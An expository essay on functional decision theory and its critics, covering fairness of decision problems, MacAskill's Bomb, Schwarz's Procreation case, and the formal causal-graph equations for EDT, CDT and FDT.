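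Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone can rig a problem in favour of a bad theory. In their example, a reliable predictor rewards followers of "alphabetical decision theory", who always choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and punishes everyone else. The rewards don't make alphabetical decision theory a good theory, and a causal theorist can likewise argue that the rewards for one-boxing don't make it the right choice.

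Yudkowsky and Soares answer partly by appeal to the burden of proof. We already know that the alphabetical rule is bad, because it gives bad advice nearly everywhere else. They think the smoking lesion gives us similar grounds to distrust EDT. When we have such grounds, we may explain a flawed theory's success in an isolated case by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. But to explain FDT's success that way, a critic has to assume that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point at issue. This complaint is reasonable, but a two-boxer can also accuse FDT's defenders of assuming what is in dispute, because FDT's winnings count in its favour only if final wealth measures rationality, which she denies.

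Yudkowsky and Soares also think the comparison with the alphabet is weak. The alphabetical predictor responds to how people reach their decisions, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the predicted decision. They argue that an agent may not control which procedure she runs, but she does control what she does, and to get the million she only has to take one box predictably. A causal theorist will object to the word "predictably", because the agent controls whether she takes one box but cannot influence a prediction that has already been made.

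### Three ways to compare earnings

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that "gets the most utility" has no settled meaning in the FDT paper. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes compare people who follow different theories, and sometimes average the results of facing one dilemma repeatedly. Elsewhere they speak of utility "in expectation" without saying when the agent forms the expectation, or they count what she would receive in circumstances other than her own.

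The choice of measure matters in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose that half of a population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with the lesion smoke but 10% of people without it do. With the cancer rates and payoffs given earlier, smokers would average $109,000 and non-smokers $892,000. If we judge choices by how rich the people who make them are, abstaining beats smoking as clearly as one-boxing beats two-boxing.

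Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that smoking didn't make the smokers worse off. We could check this with a lottery that tells people at random whether to smoke, after it is settled who has the lesion. Half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers would then have the lesion, and the smokers would come out $1,000 ahead. But if we held the same kind of lottery in Newcomb's problem, after the predictor had filled the boxes, the two-boxers would also come out $1,000 ahead.

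A lottery yields both of FDT's verdicts only if it assigns decision functions instead of acts, and does so before the predictor studies anyone. People assigned a one-boxing function will then do far better than people assigned a two-boxing one. People assigned a smoking function will still finish $1,000 ahead of those assigned an abstaining one, because the function doesn't affect who has the lesion.

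| Comparison | Newcomb's problem: one box / both boxes | Smoking lesion: abstain / smoke | Theory with the same verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of what people choose | $990,000 / $11,000 | $892,000 / $109,000 | EDT |
| Late lottery over acts, with half of the boxes full | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | CDT |
| Early lottery over decision functions | $990,000 / $11,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | FDT |

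Each theory wins the comparison that preserves the connections agents should care about according to that theory. The early lottery is the right comparison for an engineer designing an agent, or for a parent who can choose what her daughter will believe. But someone standing in front of the boxes is not designing an agent. Using the early lottery to judge her choice therefore assumes what the argument from utility was supposed to show, that she should reason as if she were.

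An engineer may not need FDT either. Schwarz points out that the engineer could build a CDT agent with different desires. An agent proud enough to ruin a blackmailer, even when doing so harms itself, will rarely receive a threat, and an agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate with the twin. Schwarz adds that a CDT agent of this kind would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but that such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

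Yudkowsky and Soares say that it would be "great news" to hear that a daughter follows FDT, yet they reject good news as a guide to action in the lesion case. MacAskill argues that a parent's hopes depend on the facts. If his daughter might carry a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. If he knew what was in the opaque boxes and she didn't, he would hope that she follows CDT. One reader objected that the daughter is born with or without the gene, so her decision theory makes no difference to her health. This objection holds if the parent is choosing a theory for her, but not if he is only hoping for good news about her.

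MacAskill's broader complaint is that FDT isn't competing with CDT and EDT. He distinguishes a standard of success from a procedure for meeting it. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb about developing her pieces. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, he says, whereas most of the claims about FDT's earnings concern which procedure an agent should run. No human brain could carry out the calculations these theories require, so the best procedure for a human being would be something else.

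Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to FDT, replied that we can judge what an algorithm returns for a given input instead of judging the whole procedure. A person's limited brainpower doesn't count against FDT on that measure. Demski's reply doesn't settle whether we should judge outputs, though.

### What makes a problem fair?

No decision theory can do best in every problem, because for any theory there could be a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to everyone except its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They also accept that people can do worse in one problem because they would behave sensibly in another, as when a mind reader gives $1,000,000 only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

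They therefore limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival. The claim would be false without this restriction, so any unclarity about what counts as "fair" also makes the claim unclear.

A footnote in their paper describes a case they can't resolve. Someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Suppose there are two doors and the copy goes through the left one. Carl, their CDT agent, can avoid punishment by using the right door, but Fiona can't, because the copy always chooses as she does. The punishment depends only on which door a person uses, so the problem seems to fit the informal definition of fairness, and FDT still loses.

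Yudkowsky and Soares consider this game unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with Carl's in a matching game, where a copy of Carl determines which door is safe. Carl loses that game for the same reason Fiona loses hers. But they know of no principled and general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another, and they aren't sure a counterpart always exists.

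The difficulty affects ordinary problems too. When Carl and Fiona each face Newcomb's problem, Carl's predictor has studied Carl and Fiona's has studied Fiona. We call this the same problem because we describe the predictor as someone who has studied whoever is choosing. If we described the copy in the footnote the same way, as "a copy of whoever is choosing", Carl and Fiona would both lose, whereas only Fiona is sure to lose if we describe it as "a copy of Fiona". The definition of fairness doesn't specify which description to use.

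Schwarz finds a further ambiguity in the word "depends". If an outcome depends on behaviour whenever behaviour is evidence for it, then EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist would prefer a stricter kind of dependence, but she can then deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the agent's payoff depends partly on the contents of box B, which the agent does not control. Schwarz finds a reading on which FDT agents earn more over time in many fair problems, but he considers it "tailored to FDT".

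### Does the class of fair problems grow to suit the theory?

The narrowest class contains problems whose payoffs depend only on the agent's act, its effects and chance. Examples are betting on a die and choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. CDT does as well as any theory on these problems, because nothing correlates with the act except its effects. A causal theorist could call only these problems fair and then claim that no theory outperforms CDT.

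Timeless decision theory needs a wider class of fair problems, in which payoffs depend on the agent's decision. Her decision can affect her payoff through her act, but also because a predictor foresaw it or a twin reached the same one. With this wider class, Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma count as fair.

Updateless decision theory needs a still wider class of fair problems. In counterfactual mugging, an agent's payoff when the coin lands one way depends on what she would have done had it landed the other way, so we have to consider her whole policy, not just her decision in the situation she is actually in. The manuscript that Schwarz refereed included such cases by defining fair problems in terms of the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". The version cited here mentions only her behaviour in the dilemma at hand, although it later treats the transparent boxes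 as a fair test.

The principle behind this expansion is that, at every stage, anyone who wants the reward can earn it by behaving in the required way, whatever theory she holds.

The widest class also has a precedent in game theory. Demski points out that game theorists already describe single-player games as trees, which include chance events and points where the player knows only part of what has happened. A strategy for such a game is a policy, and UDT chooses the one with the best average result, as judged from the start of the game. These trees can't represent punishing someone for following a particular theory, so they need no separate test of fairness. Demski acknowledges that they leave out games with several players and uncertainty about logical facts.

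The boundary of the class is harder to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it's unfair for one decision problem to punish behaviour in a different one, but it is unclear whether the two sides of the coin in counterfactual mugging are one problem or two. Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem, shows that the answer can determine whether a problem is fair. Taken alone, Newcomb's Revenge is unfair. But if a fair coin decides whether an agent will face it or the original problem, and she will know which one she is in, the combination is a single dilemma whose payoffs depend on her policy, so it counts as fair.

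With infallible predictors, someone who takes one box in the original problem and both in the Revenge case receives $1,000,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, an average of $500,500. Someone who always takes both boxes receives $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, an average of $501,000. A UDT agent whose prior gives the two problems equal probability should therefore take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Under the policy-based test of fairness, one-boxing wins only if the agent begins with the right beliefs about which situations she might meet.

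So the class of problems expands by a rule that someone could have stated in advance, not by adding whatever problems FDT happens to win. But UDT is almost guaranteed to succeed in the widest class, because policies determine payoffs there and UDT tells the agent to choose the policy with the best average payoff. Its success there is therefore weak evidence that choosing policies is the rational way to decide.

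### Bomb

MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show the harm that following the best policy can do. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a live bomb in Left, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else or any future prediction. CDT and EDT recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left.

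Suppose first that you are choosing a policy in advance, and that the predictor will simulate how you respond to seeing the bomb. Suppose also that burning to death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, the figure used for death in Parfit's hitchhiker. If your policy is to take Left, you burn only if the predictor makes a mistake, so your expected loss is a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. If your policy is to take Right when you see a bomb, you almost always see one and pay $100. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing about 100 trillion trillion dollars.

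Once you have seen the bomb, taking Left costs $1,000,000 and taking Right costs $100, so Right is better by $999,900 whatever the predictor's error rate. An FDT agent still uses the calculation made in advance. With these figures, she takes Left unless the predictor is wrong more often than about once in 10,000 predictions.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted the same reasoning in a less gruesome case. A blackmailer has a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000, and she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment for 0.09% of refusers, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost $1,000,000.

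MacAskill thinks Bomb refutes FDT because of a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility, because nothing is uncertain.

Demski compares this objection to criticizing a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. If a trillion trillion people would take Left and as many would take Right, we should expect one person in the first group to burn to death and the rest to pay nothing, while nearly everyone in the second group pays $100. Demski also holds that a decision problem should come with an account of how people get into it. In Bomb, that account includes the predictor's error rate, so he thinks we should use that rate when we compare policies. MacAskill can agree that Left is the better policy, but he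 is asking what to do when you are the one person looking at a bomb.

MacAskill also objects to judging choices by the prior. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He says that choosing by your prior would give you avocado. Demski has a good answer, which is that the best policy by your prior is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like. UDT lets evidence guide an act in that way. Bomb is different because your response to the evidence helped to determine whether you would see it.

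Several readers responded that Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the hitchhiker should not pay once she has reached the city, but a consistent causal decision theorist already accepts this.

Another common defence of Left is that you might be the predictor's simulation. One reader explained that the strength of this defence depends on what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, your response to a bomb didn't influence the prediction, and UDT agrees that you should take Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, you may not be able to tell whether you are the simulation. But a selfish person could still reason that her choice matters to her only if she is real, in which case taking Left would burn her to death. UDT can't accommodate that kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". FDT's verdict in Bomb therefore depends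 on what the agent cares about as well as on how she reasons.

A critic can instead stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so that a conscious agent knows she is real. Defenders answer that the difference in consciousness could affect what each chooses, which makes the predictor's accuracy hard to explain.

The horror of the example might also distort our judgement. One reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. With an error rate of 1%, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, while a policy of taking Right on seeing the fine costs $99. Choosing Left no longer seems insane, but a critic can still make the same objection, because someone who sees the fine will lose $900 more by taking Left.

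### Procreation

Schwarz offers a case with no bomb or vengeful demon in which FDT agents still seem to do worse. You are deciding whether to have children. You know having them would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, he might well have done so, and you might not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children.

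Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0. If the chance that your father's decision followed yours in this way is above 90%, FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent takes her existence for granted, compares 100 with 10 and remains childless, so she has a much better life than an FDT agent who has children.

One of Schwarz's readers replied that the story leads to a regress. Your father had children because his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back. Some ancestor must have existed whose existence didn't depend on the same reasoning, and under FDT he should have remained childless. If every decision in the family had to match, nobody could face the problem. If the decisions match only with high probability, the reader argued, FDT still does better because it makes your existence more likely.

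Schwarz answered that he had never meant the decisions to match with certainty, so a CDT agent can outperform an FDT agent without contradiction. He also saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

The case resembles the game with Fiona's copy. Schwarz's successful CDT agent has a father who followed FDT, so she benefits from his misery without repeating it. If her father had followed CDT, he would probably have remained childless and she wouldn't exist. FDT families do better if we count people who were never born as having received 0, while CDT agents with FDT fathers do better if we count only those who were born. It would be strange to insist on counting the unborn just because FDT wins that way, but Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly object that Schwarz hasn't given the two agents matching fathers.

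### What counts as performing better?

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni make a more general case against arguments of this type. They argue that principles requiring a way of forming beliefs or making decisions to "perform well" give little guidance about what to do. We already need a standard of performance to say that one procedure performs better than another. They grant that everyone can agree that it's bad to take a sequence of actions when you are certain that another would be better for you. This minimal standard doesn't decide Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers and two-boxers compare different alternatives. A two-boxer is certain that leaving the $1,000 would make her poorer, given what is in the boxes, while a one-boxer is almost certain that people with a two-boxing policy end up poorer.

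Schwarz would judge a decision theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He says selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, but admits he can't prove to an opponent that it is the right one.

The same disagreement returned in the summer of 2026, when critics argued that defenders of FDT count only the utility that depends on an agent's decision algorithm. A causal theorist can equally say that her theory earns the most utility by causal means, and an evidential theorist can say the same of evidential means. Some of the critics' examples were jokes, such as that following FDT lowers your utility because philosophers in the actual world will think you silly. Defenders replied that critics could construct such examples against any theory, which is why they had restricted their claim to fair problems.

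*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) concedes that FDT may be poorly defined and sketches a practical version meant to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections. It also argues that decision theory blends into game theory whenever a predictor considers what someone would do in circumstances that may never arise. For example, refusing to pay a blackmailer can be a good strategy overall and still look irrational on the rare occasion when someone makes the threat anyway.

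This makes FDT's behaviour in Bomb less mysterious, but game theorists have two standards for a strategy. Under the first, it need only be best from the start of the game. Under the second, which Demski calls subgame-optimality, each move must also be best from the point at which the player makes it. FDT's recommendation in Bomb meets the first standard and CDT's meets the second, so translating the case into a game doesn't settle which standard is rational.

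Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposed reconciling academic philosophers and FDT's defenders by treating the puzzles as about something separate from decision theory, roughly the value of cooperating with your past self. The post quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who thinks that much of the disagreement between the two groups comes from different ideas about what decision theory is for.

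In the discussion of Schmied's post, one reader rejected the truce. This reader argued that judging an act rational is part of judging what one ought to do, so nobody should concede that we must make our future selves irrational while a more elegant account of rationality remains possible. Another reader thought that the best algorithm to adopt doesn't produce the rational act, much as the best moral rules sometimes forbid the act with the best consequences. Schmied disagreed with that too, believing that FDT's defenders are right to call the seemingly irrational act correct but haven't explained why, and that an explanation would have to come from metaphysics.

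## What does the formal definition add to the informal argument?

Yudkowsky and Soares follow their informal case with an equation for each theory. Given a model of a dilemma, these equations determine what an EDT, CDT or FDT agent would do. But they don't provide the model, and much of the disagreement over FDT is about that model.

### The three equations

All three theories tell an agent to maximize expected utility, so they share a starting point:

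> EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here *a* is an act, *x* is what the agent has observed, *o* is a possible outcome and U(o) is its utility. Σ means that she adds the results for every outcome. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that *o* would come about if she did *a* after observing *x*. The hooked arrow stands for that "if". The theories differ in what the arrow means, and James Joyce's representation theorem for expected utility leaves its meaning open.

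EDT reads it as ordinary conditional probability:

> EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

*P* is the probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs, and *V* is the utility she ends up with. E(V | ...) is the expected value of *V* given whatever follows the bar. OBS and ACT are the variables for what she observes and what she does. "Argmaxₐ" means "the act *a* that makes the following quantity greatest". The formula expresses the test of which act would be the best news.

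CDT needs some extra information:

> CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

*G* is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The "do" operation comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of causation. To carry out do(ACT = a), the agent sets ACT to *a*, cuts any arrows leading into it, then follows the arrows leading out and recalculates only the variables she reaches. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) applies this to the smoking lesion. If someone sets a person's smoking from outside, her lesion doesn't change, because in the model smoking doesn't cause the lesion.

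An FDT agent wants to vary the output of her decision function instead of her physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares first write her rule with an operator called "true", which would take a mathematical statement and return the probabilities that would hold if the statement were true. It could tell us, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They admit that it isn't clear how to define such an operator, so they ask for a larger graph instead:

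> FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

*G* now contains arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well as causation. The expression inside the "do" is a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever her decision function returns on these inputs. The expression on the left is the answer she works out. She can use the variable before she knows the answer, just as she can write "6288 + 1048" before adding. Her model has to contain a name for itself, but this self-reference is not a problem, because a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build such structures.

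The observation *x* no longer appears as something the agent conditions on. She uses it to decide which variable to set.

### Newcomb's problem under each equation

For an EDT agent, the equation gives the values stated earlier: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one-boxing, and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing. (The 2017 paper prints $999,000 for the first figure, evidently by mistake, since it gives $990,000 for the same sum under FDT.)

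In the CDT agent's graph, her predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. When she sets her act, she cuts the first arrow, so the prediction stays the same. Let *p* be her probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. If she expects the predictor to have foreseen her two-boxing, *p* is about 1%, and she compares $10,000 with $11,000.

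In the FDT agent's graph, a variable for the output of her decision function replaces her predisposition. Arrows run from this variable to her act and the prediction, so both change when she sets it. Her sums are therefore the same as the EDT agent's, as Topper (2020) also calculates in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*.

An FDT agent who follows this reasoning will be almost certain that she takes one box, and so about 99% certain that box B is full. She still leaves the extra $1,000, because she doesn't use her confidence about the actual box when she compares her options. To evaluate two-boxing, she sets her decision function to "both boxes", and the prediction changes along with it.

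With transparent boxes, an EDT or CDT agent who sees the million compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only box B. An FDT agent instead sets the variable for how she responds to a full box. If she would take only box B, she gets the million unless the predictor errs, so her expected payoff is at least $990,000. If she would take both, she sees a full box only when the predictor errs. Those cases contribute $10,010 to her expected payoff, and the cases where she finds box B empty add at most $990.

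MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two parts of this reasoning. Their graphs pair each variable with a second variable representing the rule that governs it, so an agent's decision rule appears separately from her act. They treat FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent intervenes on her decision rule without conditioning on what she has seen, and she reads the arrows as logical dependence instead of physical causation. Only the first change matters for the transparent boxes, because the agent's rule physically influenced the prediction. An updateless version of CDT would therefore leave the $1,000 too.

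The second change matters for twins, two agents who run the same source code. If we physically alter the compiled code on one agent's machine, her twin carries on as before. But if we imagine the code itself working differently wherever it runs, both agents change, and only this logical reading gives the FDT agent a reason to cooperate. So some of FDT's distinctive verdicts don't require us to suppose anything mathematically impossible. A causal theorist will still ask why someone choosing an act should evaluate her rule.

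### One arrow

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a prediction should depend on the decision function when cancer shouldn't. For EDT and CDT, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are the same model with different labels, but an FDT agent needs a different graph for each. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction, but not to the cancer.

We can see how much depends on that arrow by applying the FDT equation with and without it in each problem. The figures for the lesion use the simplest model, with only the labels changed.

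| Graph given to the FDT agent | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| With the arrow | One box $990,000, both boxes $11,000 | Refrain $990,000, smoke $11,000 |
| Without the arrow | Both boxes ahead by $1,000 | Smoking ahead by $1,000 |

The top-left and bottom-right cells show FDT's advertised verdicts. All four cells use the same equation, so the modeller's choice of arrows determines the verdict.

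Yudkowsky and Soares choose as they do because a predictor reasons about what the agent will decide and a lesion doesn't. But this repeats the informal argument from the calculators, and the equation doesn't strengthen it. The equation does prove that anyone who accepts the two graphs can consistently one-box and smoke by a single rule, contrary to what Gibbard and Harper held.

### Two utility functions for one smoker

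The lesion problem also requires an unusual agent. The lesion makes people love smoking, so someone who knew her own tastes would already know whether she had it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe two utility functions. Smoking is worth $1,000 under U_S and −$1 under U_R. People with the lesion have U_S and people without it have U_R, but the agent can't tell which is hers.

Two utility functions mean two world-models and so two decision functions, and the lesion determines which of them controls the agent's body. Let *p* be the probability that she has the lesion, and *q* the probability that the decision function of someone without it would return "smoke". Now take an agent who does have the lesion. If her function returns "smoke", she calculates an expected utility of

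> p($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p)($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The $10,000 and $990,000 are the million for not dying of cancer, multiplied by survival chances of 1% and 99%. If her function returns "refrain", the sum is the same without the first $1,000. Smoking is therefore worth *p* × $1,000 more, or $500 if she thinks she has a 50% chance of having the lesion. The advantage shrinks as *p* falls because this function controls what she does only if she has the lesion.

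Ellery Eells objected that the problem, once fully formalized, is contrived, because it asks people to choose without knowing their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. In their model, the agent also calculates with U_S without being aware that she is doing so. She can't identify the variable that her own calculation sets, although the modeller can.

### Dai's mathematical intuition

UDT has a similar gap in a different place. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes the agent as a program, S, that receives an input X and must return an output Y. The world is another program that runs S somewhere inside it. Since the agent may not know which program her world is, she considers a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on, and the complete histories E1, E2 and so on that they might produce. Her rule is to return the output Y that maximizes

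> Σ P_Y(E1, E2, ...) · U(E1, E2, ...)

U measures how much she values a set of histories, and P_Y is her probability for those histories supposing that S returns Y. The sum runs over all possible sets.

An output's consequences are easy to trace when a world program runs S itself on input X, because the program then receives Y. But a predictor may use a different program that gives the same answers as S, and the agent then needs to know that the two are equivalent. Dai leaves this to his "mathematical intuition subroutine", which supplies P_Y. He also calls the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty "a temporary placeholder".

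In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, the agent's decision depends on the mathematical intuition subroutine. The $10,000 depends on a function that predicts what S would return on heads, and Dai's code doesn't show how that function works. Since paying costs $100 and the prize is $10,000, the agent pays if the subroutine estimates that choosing to pay raises the probability of a prediction of payment by more than one percentage point. If the subroutine treats S and the predicting function as unrelated, an agent following UDT keeps her $100.

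The formal definition answers one worry, that an agent who never updates can't learn. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, where the agent scores points by predicting the colour of each ball as it comes out. The best policy is to report the proportion of red balls remaining, so she says one half at first and four ninths after seeing a red ball. She behaves just as an agent who updates would, without a separate updating step.

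Later work replaces the mathematical intuition in Dai's rule with a definite procedure in simple cases, by having the agent search for proofs. But in the general case the rule is as incomplete as an FDT equation without its graph.

### Is the difficulty only technical?

If a decision function returns "one box" on a given input, it is logically impossible for it to return anything else on that input. To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent therefore has to consider a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such conditionals FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical".

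They consider whether an agent could avoid this impossible supposition by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function, instead of if her own function returned something else. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor studied the function she actually has. To make the prediction match her choice, she must imagine the predictor treating her actual function as though it behaved like the new one, which is the same impossible supposition.

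They call the problem technical partly because mathematicians reason comfortably from claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs to handle only a narrow class of counterpossibles, about how other people's predictions depend on her decision, which people already handle fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent can be almost certain that her function returns "one box" and must still work out what would follow if it didn't. She is more like someone who knows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336 and has to say what would be different if it were 3159.

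Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents imagine impossible things too. If the world is deterministic, a CDT agent can perform only one act, yet she compares several. Topper makes the same point about any deterministic decision procedure, which has to evaluate what would happen if it returned *c* even though it can only return *b*. But the CDT agent's supposition is easier to understand. It is like imagining that a faulty calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while arithmetic stays the same, whereas an FDT agent has to suppose that the sum itself is different.

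They also argue that CDT takes its causal graph as given, so FDT may take its larger graph as given. This is true of the equations, and a CDT agent with the wrong graph will also make mistakes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the argument some support. Classical game theory assumes that when one player considers changing her policy, everyone else's stays the same, which can be false when the players' policies are related. The paper's framework replaces this assumption with an explicit probability distribution over how the agents and their environment might be related. Omitting an arrow from a graph therefore needs as much justification as including one.

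We know how to test a causal graph by experiment, but no such experiment will reveal a purely logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues describe how to estimate the values a CDT agent needs. We find enough similar agents facing the same problem, assign them acts at random in a way no predictor could have foreseen, and record what they receive. We could also assign decision rules at random before the predictor studies anyone, and see whether the predictions change. But suppose that calculators in Paris and Tokyo both compute 6288 + 1048. Rewiring the one in Paris doesn't change what the one in Tokyo shows. To test the logical dependence directly, we would have to change the sum of the two numbers, which is impossible.

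The arrows can't be derived from logic alone either. In a case from an early discussion of timeless decision theory, a transparent box is full if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's decision function returns "one box", or some remote digit of pi is even. The agent sees that the box is full. If she takes one box, she can infer that the digit is odd, and if she takes both, that it is even. If she thought that everything she could infer from her choice depended on it, she would believe she controlled the digit. Defenders want a graph with arrows from the decision and from the digit to the box, so that imagining a different decision changes the box's contents but not the digit. But any two of these three facts determine the third, and logic doesn't determine which to hold fixed. One proposed rule produces the graph defenders want by treating the observed box as a physical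 effect of both computations, though its proposer admitted that the rule looked somewhat ad hoc.

A general requirement on causal models doesn't help much either. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* states a consistency condition, under which setting a variable to the value it already has must leave everything else unchanged. This constrains what an agent may suppose about the option she actually takes, but the dispute is about the option she doesn't.

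Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They say that FDT's equation rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's, and that they don't know whether anyone can construct the required graph satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. In 2020, Topper still described FDT's biggest open problem as the lack of a method for detecting logical dependencies from data. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with CDT is sound for a predictor who has physically examined the agent, but it fails for distant twins and independently built calculators, where FDT most needs logical dependence.

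### Which algorithm is the predictor running?

MacAskill doubts that there is always a correct graph to find. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It might compute the negative of each answer, or it might compute just what ours does, in a country where people write positive numbers with a minus sign. He argues that the physical facts about the two machines don't determine which description is correct. If so, there may be no fact about whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and FDT's advice depends on how we interpret the predictor's symbols. If we instead count any process that matches the algorithm step for step as running it, and some process in the US economy happened to match, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

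He also objects to supposing that a mathematical truth is false. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 might have no atoms in it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer this more easily, because they don't think of hypotheticals as other worlds. They compare them to notes on scratch paper, which an agent uses to rank her options and then discards. On that view she changes only what the graph requires, so the atoms stay. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to explain what makes one graph better than another.

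Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. Suppose that Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. MacAskill thinks that FDT would most naturally treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction. Defenders could say that the prediction subjunctively depends on the decision even here, but nobody can check that claim without an account of subjunctive dependence. He concludes that FDT is less a theory than a "promissory note".

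A related objection concerns borderline predictors. A physical process might cause both a tendency to one-box and money in the box. FDT treats this process like the lesion and recommends two-boxing. But if the process works through an agent who looks at it, works out that someone will one-box, and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. We could make the process more like a predictor in tiny steps, and at some step FDT's recommendation would have to change. MacAskill finds it implausible that so small a physical difference could matter.

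A theory can switch its recommendation without being at fault. EDT switches from one-boxing to two-boxing when the predictor's accuracy falls below 50.05%, where the two options are worth almost the same. In MacAskill's sequence, the advantage of one-boxing drops from $979,000 to minus $1,000 in a single step, although the predictor's accuracy stays the same.

An FDT agent could smooth out the drop by assigning a probability to the arrow. If she thinks there is a chance *w* that the prediction depends on her decision function, the expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by $980,000 × *w* − $1,000. This advantage shrinks gradually as *w* falls and reaches zero when *w* is about 0.1%, so she should one-box even if she strongly doubts that the dependence exists. But this reply requires a fact for her to be uncertain about. If MacAskill is right that interpretation alone determines which algorithm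 a process runs, it is unclear what *w* is the probability of.

### The pragmatic repair

The pragmatic version of FDT proposed in 2026 gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. It asks only whether the agent can find a usable match between her own decision process and something else in the world. She follows four steps:

1. Work out the act that CDT recommends and its expected utility.
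2. Search for processes that probably match her own, up to a relabelling of inputs and outputs.
3. For each match, find the best way to respond on the assumption that the other process responds correspondingly. Weight the result by the probability that the match is real, and use the CDT estimate for the remaining probability.
4. Adopt the best response found if it beats the CDT act. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

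The two calculators match once we relabel the minus sign, and the agent doesn't need to know what the foreign one "really" computes. The match can also be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike only to a low offer. Nobody has found a match with the economy that an agent could use.

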